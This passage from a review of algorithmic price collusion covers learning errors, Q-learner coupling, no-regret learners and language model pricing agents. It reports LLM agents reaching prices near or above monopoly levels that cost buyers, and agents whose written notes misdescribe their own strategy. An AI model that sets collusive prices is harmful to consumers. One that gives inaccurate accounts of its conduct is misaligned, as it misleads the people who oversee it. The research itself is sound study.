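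In the worked example, suppose both sellers' test prices averaged 3. Their tests were independent, so their first estimates are sound, and both move to the best reply of 3.25. Each expected to lose half a unit of sales but loses only a quarter of a unit, because the other has raised its price too. Demand now looks less sensitive to price than it is, so both raise their prices again. If the test prices averaged 4, both first cut to 3.5. Each expected to gain one unit but gains only half a unit, so further cuts look less worthwhile than they are.

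The main theorem is that prices end up above the competitive level if every seller's average test price was above its best reply to the others' average, or if every seller's was below. It holds in the limit where both phases are long. The key step in the proof is that once all prices are moving in the same direction relative to their past averages, no seller can be the first to turn back, so the correlation never dies out. With two sellers, the condition holds for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average test prices.

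A second theorem gives the size of the effect when all sellers test prices around the same average, vary them very little and then go on pricing for a very long time. If the average test price is below the competitive level, prices rise to the joint-profit level, provided the permitted range includes it. If it is between the two levels, prices stay at that average. In the example, an average test price of 3 leads to a price of 5, while an average of 4 leads to a price of 4. When test prices vary more, the final price is closer to 3.33.

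Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 Boston rentals, using a more realistic demand model in which the rents that would maximize joint profit were mostly 24 to 26 percent above the observed rents. With 50 test rounds and 450 pricing rounds, the median rent finished above the competitive level for most starting points. In a separate test of timing, most of the increase came within 50 pricing rounds. Baek and colleagues assumed that the observed rents were competitive and that each rental was a separate firm, so the simulation doesn't show that Boston landlords overcharged tenants.

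*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about sellers that never stop experimenting. It compares "oblivious" sellers, which ignore rivals' prices, with "informed" sellers, which include those prices in their demand model. Demand is linear and noisy, and every seller adds an independent random amount to its calculated price.

If oblivious sellers let these random changes fade away, their average prices settle, but where they settle depends on chance. Wu and Zeevi simulated a market with a competitive price of 1.56 and a joint-profit price of 2.08. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers' random changes faded at the same rate, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one seller's changes faded much more slowly than the other's. Wu and Zeevi also prove that if the random changes never shrink, prices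 apart from those changes converge to the competitive level, as long as experimentation is strong enough relative to the influence of rivals' prices. That condition seems stricter than necessary, since prices also converged in 18 simulated markets that violated it by a wide margin.

The two papers are compatible. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' paper stop experimenting, so the price movements they share come to dominate their data. Experimenting permanently prevents this but reduces profit. In the worked example, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 would cost a seller 0.5 a round, or about 2 percent of its competitive profit.

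### Coupling between trial-and-error learners

Q-learners can make a similar mistake without fitting a demand curve. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies programs that store one value for each price and no record of the rival's prices, so they cannot punish a price cut.

In one of the markets studied, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, and buyers go to the cheaper one. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Charging 0.5 is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does.

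Suppose both programs charge 2 and estimate the value of that price at about 1. Occasional experiments reveal that 0.5 earns 1.25, and one program switches. The other then earns less and soon switches too. Once both charge 0.5, the estimated value of that price falls towards 0.625. The estimate for 2 stays high because it is based mostly on rounds in which both programs charged 2, and neither has charged 2 against a rival at 0.5 often enough to learn that doing so earns nothing. Both return to 2, and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

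More exploration corrects the outdated value, but the programs may need to explore a lot. Banchio and Mantegazza analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. In this game, coupling disappears only if the programs choose at random at least two thirds of the time. Studies of Q-learning in games typically use 10 percent or less, and at 10 percent the formula implies that both programs cooperate about 99 percent of the time. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same values, but the cycles also appear in simulations without that assumption.

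In Hansen and colleagues' study, by contrast, prices stayed competitive when the programs made only 1 percent of their choices at random. Those programs averaged all past results and had 91 prices to choose from, so a rate of random choice that keeps prices competitive for one design may be far too low for another.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also trace seemingly collusive behaviour to poor exploration. They simulate programs that buy and sell a storable good, with battery operation as the application. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued from earlier experiments that programs learn to punish price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), they accept that some high prices have another cause, and show that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

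### Updating the prices a seller did not try

A program can also correct the outdated value without more experiments. After each round, it can calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update all its values. In the market above, a program charging 0.5 would calculate that 2 would have earned nothing. The value of 2 would then fall towards zero, so the program would have no reason to go back to it.

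Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated both ways of learning. Programs that updated only the estimated value of the price they had charged could end up near the monopoly price, while those that updated the values of all prices could price competitively. Banchio and Mantegazza later explained the difference by proving that, in their class of learners, a program that updates all its values at the same speed learns to choose the best action whenever one action is best whatever the rival does. They extend the result to Asker and colleagues' market, where a unit costs 2 and sellers choose from 100 prices up to 10. Prices in that market settle at about 2.03 or 2.13.

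Such updating requires a correct model of demand, which the sellers in the worked example lack. A seller that charges 5 and believes demand is 10 − price would calculate that a price of 3.75 earns 23.4, so it would stay at 5. Against a rival that also charges 5, the lower price would actually earn 28.1.

### Would firms correct the error?

Missed profit like the difference between 28.1 and 25 led Calvano and colleagues to argue that firms would soon discard software that overcharges by mistake. Wu and Zeevi add that informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones in the same market, and conclude that every seller should model its rivals.

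The error may be hard to notice, though. If the two prices have always moved together, the line 10 − price fits the seller's own data as well as the true formula would. The seller can discover the mistake only by changing its price while its rival's stays the same, or by starting to use the rival's prices in its estimates.

Correcting the error may not stay profitable for long either. Suppose one seller discovers the true demand and cuts its price to 3.75. It earns 3.1 more per round until the rival updates its estimates. If both prices then fall to 3.33, it earns 2.8 less per round than before the correction. A patient firm facing a rival that adapts quickly would earn more by leaving the error uncorrected, and Hansen and colleagues warn that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". Conjeaud's result for firms that choose their own exploration rates supports the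 same conclusion.

Wu and Zeevi's conclusion depends on the assumption that oblivious sellers experiment forever, which brings prices down to the competitive level and leaves the sellers with the cost of the experiments. They argue that each seller would experiment more than its rivals to avoid having the worst information. That is plausible, but they do not prove it, and two sellers that both gradually reduce their experiments could earn more by staying ignorant. The claim that firms would *soon* correct these errors therefore looks too strong. It is most convincing where a firm can test prices cheaply and its rivals are slow to respond.

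### Why the cause still matters

Buyers lose the same amount whether high prices come from threats or from learning errors. In the worked example, a price rise from 3.33 to 5 reduces consumer surplus by 19.4 a round, and the two sellers together gain 5.6 of that. The same kind of software can arrive at high prices in both ways. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* reports on a 2025 working paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US economics institute. Their simulated traders reached high profits both through threats, which they call "artificial intelligence", and through biased learning, which they call "artificial stupidity".

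The remedies can conflict. A ban on feeding rivals' prices into pricing software would make punishment harder, but it would force every seller to use the kind of demand model that caused the error in the worked example. Giving sellers more data on their rivals would help them estimate demand correctly, but also help them detect and punish price cuts. Independent experimentation looks useful against both learning errors and punishment, since den Boer and colleagues found that heavy exploration also undermines punishment schemes. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could intervene while the programs are still learning. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the designer of an automated market can prevent coupling by giving the programs enough feedback about the options they did not choose.

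An investigator with access to the software could try to tell whether a high price comes from a learning error or from the threat of punishment by lowering one seller's price and holding it there. If that seller's profit rises and stays higher until the rival has had time to re-estimate demand, the high price was probably an error. If the rival immediately cuts its own price, then returns to the old price once the test ends, that would point to punishment.

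## Learners with performance guarantees and rivals that exploit them

Some learning programs come with a mathematical guarantee against persistent errors like these. The guarantee limits regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the last section's example, a seller that keeps its price at 5 when 3.75 would earn more has a regret of 3.1 a round. A no-regret learner is a program whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rivals charge. How well this protects buyers depends on which alternative prices the guarantee covers and what software the other sellers run.

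### Two kinds of regret

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical products at whole-number prices from 1 to 10. In each round, the cheaper seller gets the one unit of demand, and sellers who tie split it equally. In this winner-takes-all market, the monopoly price is 10 and the competitive prices are 1 and 2. If both sellers charge 3, each earns 1.5 and could earn 2 by undercutting, but if both charge 2, undercutting gains nothing.

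Now suppose the sellers happen to charge the same price as each other in each of five rounds.

| Both sellers' price | Seller 1's profit | Its profit at a fixed price of 4 | Its profit if it had charged 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 14.5 | 14 | 24 |

External regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Here that price is 4, which would have earned 14, so seller 1 has no external regret. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each price the seller charged, such as replacing every 10 with 9 and every 7 with 6. The best replacements would have earned 24, so seller 1's swap regret is 9.5. The replacements can also all be the same price, so a program with no swap regret has no external regret either. But a program with no external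 regret can still have swap regret, as seller 1 does in the table.

### How a program can guarantee low regret

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest no-regret learners. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets out a version that gives each price p the weight

(1 + ε)^(Uₚ / h),

where Uₚ is the total profit that price would have earned so far, h is the highest profit possible in a round, and ε is the learning rate. In each round the program picks a price at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then updates every total.

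Suppose ε is 1, h is 10, and the program can charge 3, 6 or 9. If the rival charges 10 in the first round, the three weights rise from 1 to 1.23, 1.52 and 1.87, which gives probabilities of 27, 33 and 40 percent. If the rival then charges 5 for three rounds, only the price of 3 would have sold anything, so its probability rises to 40 percent, while the probabilities of 6 and 9 fall to 27 and 33 percent.

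With k prices, n rounds and ε set to √(ln k / n), the expected external regret per round is at most

2h·√(ln k / n).

For all ten prices in the example, this limit is 0.30 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. A limit of 0.30 is still large compared with the competitive profit of 0.5 to 1. The random choice is essential. Hartline proves that any program without it can suffer large regret forever if its opponent anticipates each move.

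Multiplicative weights requires the profit that every price would have earned. Exp3, a variant that den Boer and colleagues pitted against Q-learning, requires only the profit the seller actually earned. It divides that profit by the probability of choosing the price charged, so a price chosen one time in ten gets ten times the credit when it is chosen. A method by Blum and Mansour achieves low swap regret by running one copy of such a learner for each price. Each copy learns what to charge in place of its assigned price, and the program picks prices with probabilities that would stay the same if each price were replaced according to its copy's output.

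### When every seller has a guarantee

Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that two sellers with no swap regret end up competing in winner-takes-all markets with discrete prices, equal costs and demand that never rises with price. In the long run, each seller's average profit is at most one price step times the demand at the lowest price above cost. In the example, that limit is 1 per round.

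The proof starts with the top price, 10. A seller that charges 10 sells only when its rival also charges 10, and then earns 5. Charging 9 in those rounds would have earned 9. If the rival always charges less when the seller charges 10, the seller earns nothing and would have done better with a low enough price. Either way, a seller that keeps charging 10 has swap regret, so both sellers must almost entirely stop charging it. The same reasoning then eliminates 9 and each lower price down to 3. It stops at 2 because undercutting that price would not earn more than matching it.

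The argument fails for external regret. If the sellers in the table repeat their five prices forever, the average price is 5.8 and neither has lasting external regret. A fixed price of 9 would win the round in which both charge 10 but lose all the others, while a low fixed price would give up too much margin. Undercutting slightly in every round would be more profitable, but it would require changing the price from round to round.

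Maiti and colleagues show that such an outcome exists for every demand curve of this kind. They prove that each seller can earn at least 3.4 percent of the monopoly profit, and their calculations suggest that each can earn at most about 37 percent. With fixed demand, that upper figure corresponds to an average price of about 74 percent of the monopoly price.

The guarantee allows these outcomes, but ordinary software may never produce them. Two programmers could write the five-round cycle into their programs, with multiplicative weights as a fallback if the other seller departs from it. Both programs would satisfy the external-regret guarantee even though the arrangement looks much like a cartel, so low external regret is poor evidence that a seller is competing.

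Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are also mean-based, meaning that they almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below another's. This property rules out such cycles. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that mean-based learners converge to competitive prices, or very close to them, when sellers are alike and demand is either winner-takes-all or linear. The highest price's average profit falls behind, the programs drop that price, and the same then happens to the next highest. The proof gives little information about how long this takes. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove a similar result with a time bound that grows as k^(3k) for k prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78.

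The form of demand also affects how far prices can rise above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* calculates that, in one market with linear demand, even the least competitive outcome that low external regret allows has only prices near that level. Maiti and colleagues prove that the joint profit available to sellers with no external regret falls exponentially as the number of sellers grows, and in their calculations it is negligible with more than five sellers.

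If two sellers have different costs, low swap regret on both sides reduces the higher-cost seller's profit to zero but does not determine the price. Maiti and colleagues simulated a seller with no costs against one whose costs equalled the highest price allowed, 1. The seller with no costs could have charged almost 1 without losing a sale, yet the most common price was about 0.8, and it changed with the learning rates.

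### A tournament of standard learners

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learners against each other and against themselves in 28 markets, mainly as a benchmark for language models. Each unit cost the seller 0.10, buyers would pay up to 0.36, and sellers chose from 21 prices. Each market had ten runs of ten million periods, with exploration fading over each run. The researchers counted prices up to 0.126, two steps above cost, as competitive.

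Exp3, UCB and a version of Blum and Mansour's method learned only from their own profits. Three others used the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. The seventh was PPO, the deep-learning method that competed in Deng and colleagues' experiments but not in Frick's.

Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended with competitive prices. The exception, which ended at a price of 0.219, paired PPO with weighted fictitious play, an algorithm that sets its price as the best reply to a running estimate of the rival's prices. Prices were competitive when PPO played itself. Five of the seven markets with UCB also ended with competitive prices, but UCB against PPO ended at 0.166 and UCB against itself at 0.343, close to the ceiling.

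UCB's guarantee assumes that each price's profit varies randomly around a fixed average, which is not true when the rival is also learning. Hansen and colleagues found that two copies of UCB also tend to experiment in step. The high price looks like a learning error, because the two sellers' missed gains from undercutting totaled 217 units of profit per period, compared with one firm's monopoly profit of 260.

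*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reaches much the same result with different programs and with winner-takes-all, linear and logit demand. Prices stayed high only in markets where every seller used UCB. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms. The paper concludes that the risk of algorithmic collusion is "often overstated".

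That conclusion depends on how long the learners take to settle. In Bichler and colleagues' tournament, two learners that could evaluate every price settled within 10,000 periods. Markets without any such learner took a median of 640,000 periods, or 73 years at one price an hour, and Blum and Mansour's method took about four million against itself. Den Boer and colleagues' objection to slow Q-learners applies equally to evidence that slow learners compete. Until the learners settle, buyers often pay more than the competitive price, and a quicker rival, such as the language models Bichler and colleagues tested, can profit from the delay.

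### High prices without threats

The tournament also leaves out a seller that chooses its strategy based on its rival's software. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which one seller, the learner, runs a no-regret program, and the other, the optimiser, then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

In the market with prices from 1 to 10, suppose the optimiser randomly charges 10 or 5 with equal probability in each round, regardless of the learner's price. The learner's best fixed price is 9, which sells whenever the optimiser charges 10 and earns 4.5 a round on average. A price of 4 would sell every time but earn only 4. The learner therefore settles at 9, and the optimiser earns an average of 2.5 a round by selling whenever it charges 5. Buyers pay 7 on average. Two sellers with no swap regret would have earned at most 1 each.

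The optimiser sells nothing when it charges 10, but those rounds are still worthwhile because they keep the learner's price at 9, which lets the optimiser sell at 5 in other rounds. A stronger guarantee would not help the learner, because the coin tosses are independent and so have no pattern to exploit, and 9 is already the learner's most profitable price.

The main theorem covers two sellers with no costs in a winner-takes-all market with fixed total demand. The learner may use any no-regret program, including one with no swap regret. The optimiser may use any strategy that earns at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. Both sellers then earn a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, and the average price is a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price steps are. Competitive profits approach zero as the steps get finer.

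Even if the optimiser prices at random, choosing each price from 1 to 10 equally often, the learner settles on a price of 5 and earns 2.75, while the optimiser earns 1.25.

The learner shares in the gain because it has a no-regret guarantee. Let the monopoly price be 1 and suppose the optimiser earns c a round on average. To earn that much, the optimiser must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. If the learner had always charged c/2, it would have won or tied all of those rounds and earned at least c²/8 a round on average. A no-regret learner must do about as well.

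The proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1 percent of the monopoly profit. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimiser's best fixed mix of prices, for grids of up to 200 prices, each seller earned about 37 percent of the monopoly profit and buyers paid about 74 percent of the monopoly price. The theorem extends to logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price. However, that version removes the option of buying nothing, an option that limits prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues used.

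According to a second theorem, if one seller uses a program with no swap regret and the other uses its best fixed mix of prices, neither can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other program. If both sellers use programs with no swap regret, either could raise its own profit by switching to its best fixed mix of prices, and its rival would also gain.

A third seller makes this harder. Maiti and colleagues prove that two sellers with no swap regret are enough to bring the market price down, however many others there are. In the example, two learners would undercut each other for the sales they make when the coin lands heads. Maiti and colleagues also show that in a market with only two sellers, prices can stay high when one has no swap regret, even if the other has no external regret.

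### Is it collusion?

The second theorem is a counterexample to Calvano and colleagues' view that a high price without a reward-punishment scheme means a seller has failed to maximise profit. In the theorem, each seller does as well as it can against the other's program, and neither program contains a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand.

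One could reply that the learner's algorithm still contains a threat. While the learner charges 9, the optimiser could charge 8 in every round and earn 8 instead of 2.5. It holds back only because the learner would eventually learn to cut its own price, so the optimiser's price today does affect its rival's price later, as Harrington's definition requires. The optimiser therefore has to be patient. The theorems concern average profit over a very long run, and a firm that cared mostly about the next few months might undercut a slow learner straight away.

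The learner cuts its price only because a lower price has become more profitable, as any competing firm would. If that counted as punishment, ordinary competition would too. The optimiser doesn't react to the learner. It seems to be exploiting a predictable rival in a way that benefits the rival too. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites Hartline's proposal to class some high prices as "unilateral noncompetitive behavior" instead of collusion, and this case appears to fit.

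Regret could also be used to distinguish collusion from competition. Measured against the learner's price of 9, the optimiser's external regret is 5.5 a round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that an audit for swap regret, which it calls calibrated regret, would therefore catch the optimiser. The audit would not need evidence of a threat or an agreement. But to pass, the optimiser would have to give up a strategy that earns more for both sellers and price as if its rival would never respond.

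## Language models as price setters

The learners discussed so far start with no knowledge of markets and improve only through their own sales. A large language model has already been trained on a vast body of text, including writing about competition and price wars, before it sets its first price. In every round, researchers send the model a new prompt with the goal, the unit cost and a table of recent results, but not the demand formula. The model replies with a price and short notes, usually a plan and a few observations. It keeps no memory between calls, so the next prompt includes these notes. In Lee's illustration, the plan is to hold the price at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00. In most of these experiments, the agents cannot send each other messages.

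A language model's weights stay fixed while it sets prices, unlike a Q-learner's table, so everything it has learned about this market is in the prompt. It needs no training in the market, and prices can settle quickly. In most of Lee's markets, prices that settled did so within 30 rounds. At one price an hour, that is a little over a day, compared with about a century for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. Den Boer and colleagues' objection to slow learning therefore has little force here.

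### Two wordings of the same goal

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds at a time in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds. The prompt did not suggest punishing rivals or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was also a computer.

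They compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The volume prompt encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times, and both led to prices and profits above the competitive level in the last 50 rounds. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and joint profit came close to the monopoly profit. Agents with the profit prompt answered correctly when the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more, so the volume prompt changed the emphasis without adding information. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

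In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven runs with each prompt, prices averaged 1.73 with the profit prompt, above the competitive price of 1.473, and 1.40 with the volume prompt, below it. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann ran a two-seller simulation in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome.

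A firm could write either prompt in good faith, and questioning the model would not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### Price wars in the plans and in the prices

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affect their prices. Among 88,419 sentences from the plans, they found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. They went back to the start of each of rounds 2 to 13 in every run, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence of this kind, deleted its other notes and had it choose a price again. One of the implanted sentences began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".

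Over 3,024 such tests, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original, or about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 with the volume prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, which suggests that agents with the profit prompt were already more cautious about cutting prices. Implanting plans to undercut the rival lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers deleted the other notes in both tests, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the deletion cannot explain both results. The content of the plans therefore affects prices, although one implanted worry closes only a small part of the gap in a single round.

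It is less clear whether a price cut would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, when its rival cut its price, an agent cut its own by about a tenth as much, and roughly half of this reduction carried over into each later round. With the volume prompt, the agent's cut was only about 2 percent of its rival's.

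These estimates imply a very mild punishment. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single round, which raises its profit by 0.074. The rival's price falls by about 0.027 and then recovers, which costs the first seller about 0.026 in total, so the cut is still clearly profitable. The response to a large cut may have been stronger, since the estimate averages over price changes of all sizes. The agents' plans described the risk of price wars, but on this evidence their rivals were unlikely to start one. A firm that tested a price cut might soon discover this.

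### Four models in one market

Competing firms will often buy software built on different models, so Lee ran a four-seller version of the market with models from four companies. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its provider offered, with reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level. Lee tested all 11 markets that had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results below are for the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

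| Models in the market | Profit gain (Δ) | Average price | Buyers' loss, as a share of their loss at the monopoly price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 119% | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 111% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 101% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 68% | 14 |
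| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 31% | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 85% | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 15% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 9% | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 6% | 5 |

Claude markets captured 79 percent of the monopoly gain, Gemini markets 72 percent, and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets captured none of it, but the sellers were not competing. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, where many buyers bought nothing.

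In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Agents in DeepSeek markets wrote of tacit collusion even when undercutting had brought prices close to the competitive level. An agent's account of its strategy is poor evidence unless researchers check it against the agent's behavior, as Fish and colleagues did.

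Opening prices help explain the results for mixed markets. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Claude's opening price was the midpoint of the 0 to 5 range that the prompt allowed. Lee did not vary this range, so some of the difference between models may come from how they respond to the limits in the prompt, whereas a real shop would start from its existing prices.

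The effects of mixing models are also less certain than the differences between single-model markets. For example, Gemini and DeepSeek earned more together than the average of their separate markets, while the four-model market earned less than the average of the four single-model markets. In Lee's main test, however, none of the seven mixing effects remains significant after correcting for multiple tests. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer, since prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in only 11 of 100 runs with it.

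### Why the price leader earns less

Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that profited from the increase. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives a profit of 0.167 for each Gemini seller and 0.197 for each DeepSeek seller. The difference, 0.030, is a quarter of what a seller gains when prices go from competitive to monopoly levels.

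A Gemini seller that matched the price of 1.79 would have earned 0.187 if the others had kept their prices the same, but it usually did not match. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time and DeepSeek sellers 31 percent. By keeping its price high, the undercut seller kept the market profitable for everyone, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Economists have long described the same pattern among human firms with a price leader.

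When the models competed in pairs, DeepSeek earned more than each of the other three, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee points out that an authority looking for the firm that raised the price would find one that gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most never raised its price.

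The low rate of retaliation is also relevant to whether these high prices are tacit collusion. A seller in a settled Claude or Gemini market could have undercut its rivals without an immediate response about four times in five. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents had stopped changing them. The Q-learners' tables, by contrast, recorded the profits they had lost when rivals punished them.

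### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices depend on the sellers being alike. They tested an open-source DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters in the two-seller market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. When the prompt set both agents' discount factors to 0.95, making them patient, they charged 1.80 on average, which is 22 percent above the competitive price, compared with 31 percent for the monopoly price. When the prompt set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current round counted, both agents charged the competitive price.

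Most differences between the sellers lowered prices. A patient agent paired with an impatient one ended 10 percent above the competitive price. Two patient agents ended 7 percent above it when one had no access to its rival's past prices. That agent held its price at around 1.60 and did not respond when the other raised its price, so the other undercut it. Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learner left prices 2 percent above the competitive price, or 8 percent if the Q-learner continued to learn. A difference in model size had little effect on prices. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version of it settled 21 percent above the competitive price, though they took more than twice as long to do so.

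Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, because five sellers charged only 3 percent above the competitive price. However, they measure every market against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls when there are more sellers. Solving the demand formula for five sellers gives a lower competitive price, so their markup was higher than 3 percent.

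| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Prices reached the full monopoly level with three sellers. They never settled with five, but even the lowest price in the final round, the figure shown for five sellers, was on average well above the competitive level. Adding sellers did lower prices, but less than the paper suggests.

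Five runs per condition with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, raise further doubts about the fragility of collusion. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31. If both charged that price, each would earn 0.239, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.223. When one agent was impatient, the average price fell to 2.00, at which each would earn about 0.333, almost the full monopoly profit. Buyers still paid more than the monopoly price, and the sellers probably earned more than when both were patient.

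### How the firm connects the model to the market

In every experiment described so far, the model chooses one price in each round. Running it that often is expensive for a shop with thousands of cheap products. Bichler and colleagues compared this design with a cheaper one, in which the model assigns a probability to each price on a list and a simple program uses those probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. In the cheaper design, the model also receives a summary of its own past profits instead of the full history, and it does not see the rival's prices.

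In the winner-takes-all market, where standard learners mostly compete, buyers kept 15 percent of the available surplus when both agents used the design that chooses a price every round from the full history. When both used the other design, prices fell quickly and buyers kept 95 percent.

Bichler and colleagues altered one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products to find out which change was responsible. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, and making all the changes together cut it by about 87 percent. These estimates are rough because each variant had five runs and the results differed widely between runs. The agents' notes are consistent with the same explanation. Almost all of the notes discussed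 the rival when the agent saw the full history and the rival's prices, compared with 3 to 6 percent when it saw neither.

Firms might adopt the cheaper language model design even with no prospect of high prices. Over 2,000 rounds against Exp3, UCB, PPO or Blum and Mansour's method, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit. It undercut these standard learners while they were still experimenting with high prices. Its owner gained mainly at the rival seller's expense, and buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus.

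Hiding prices does not reliably keep them competitive, however. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that used the full history to choose a price with one that used a summary to return probabilities every round. When each could see the other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 in the last 100 rounds, just below the maximum of 0.36. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average was 0.26, still far above the competitive range, which ends at about 0.126. The second agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable while the first kept its price high. As in Lee's markets, the agent that kept its price high earned less, here only about a third of the profit.

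Those are single runs, and outcomes can vary considerably between runs. Three agents that chose a price every round averaged 0.26 towards the end of their run, while four such agents settled at the maximum. Two GPT-5.6 Terra agents, one with the full history and one with a summary, kept the price near the maximum with or without reasoning, but with reasoning on, one of them took 96 percent of the profit.

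### Telling agents not to collude

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, so an explicit instruction might be a simple remedy. Three experiments have tried one, with very different results.

Keppo and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how. Two patient agents then charged 1.04, just above the unit cost of 1, compared with 2.31 without the instruction. At 1.04 each seller earns only around a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. Impatient GPT-5-mini agents priced almost as low without any instruction, which suggests that this model tends to produce extreme prices.

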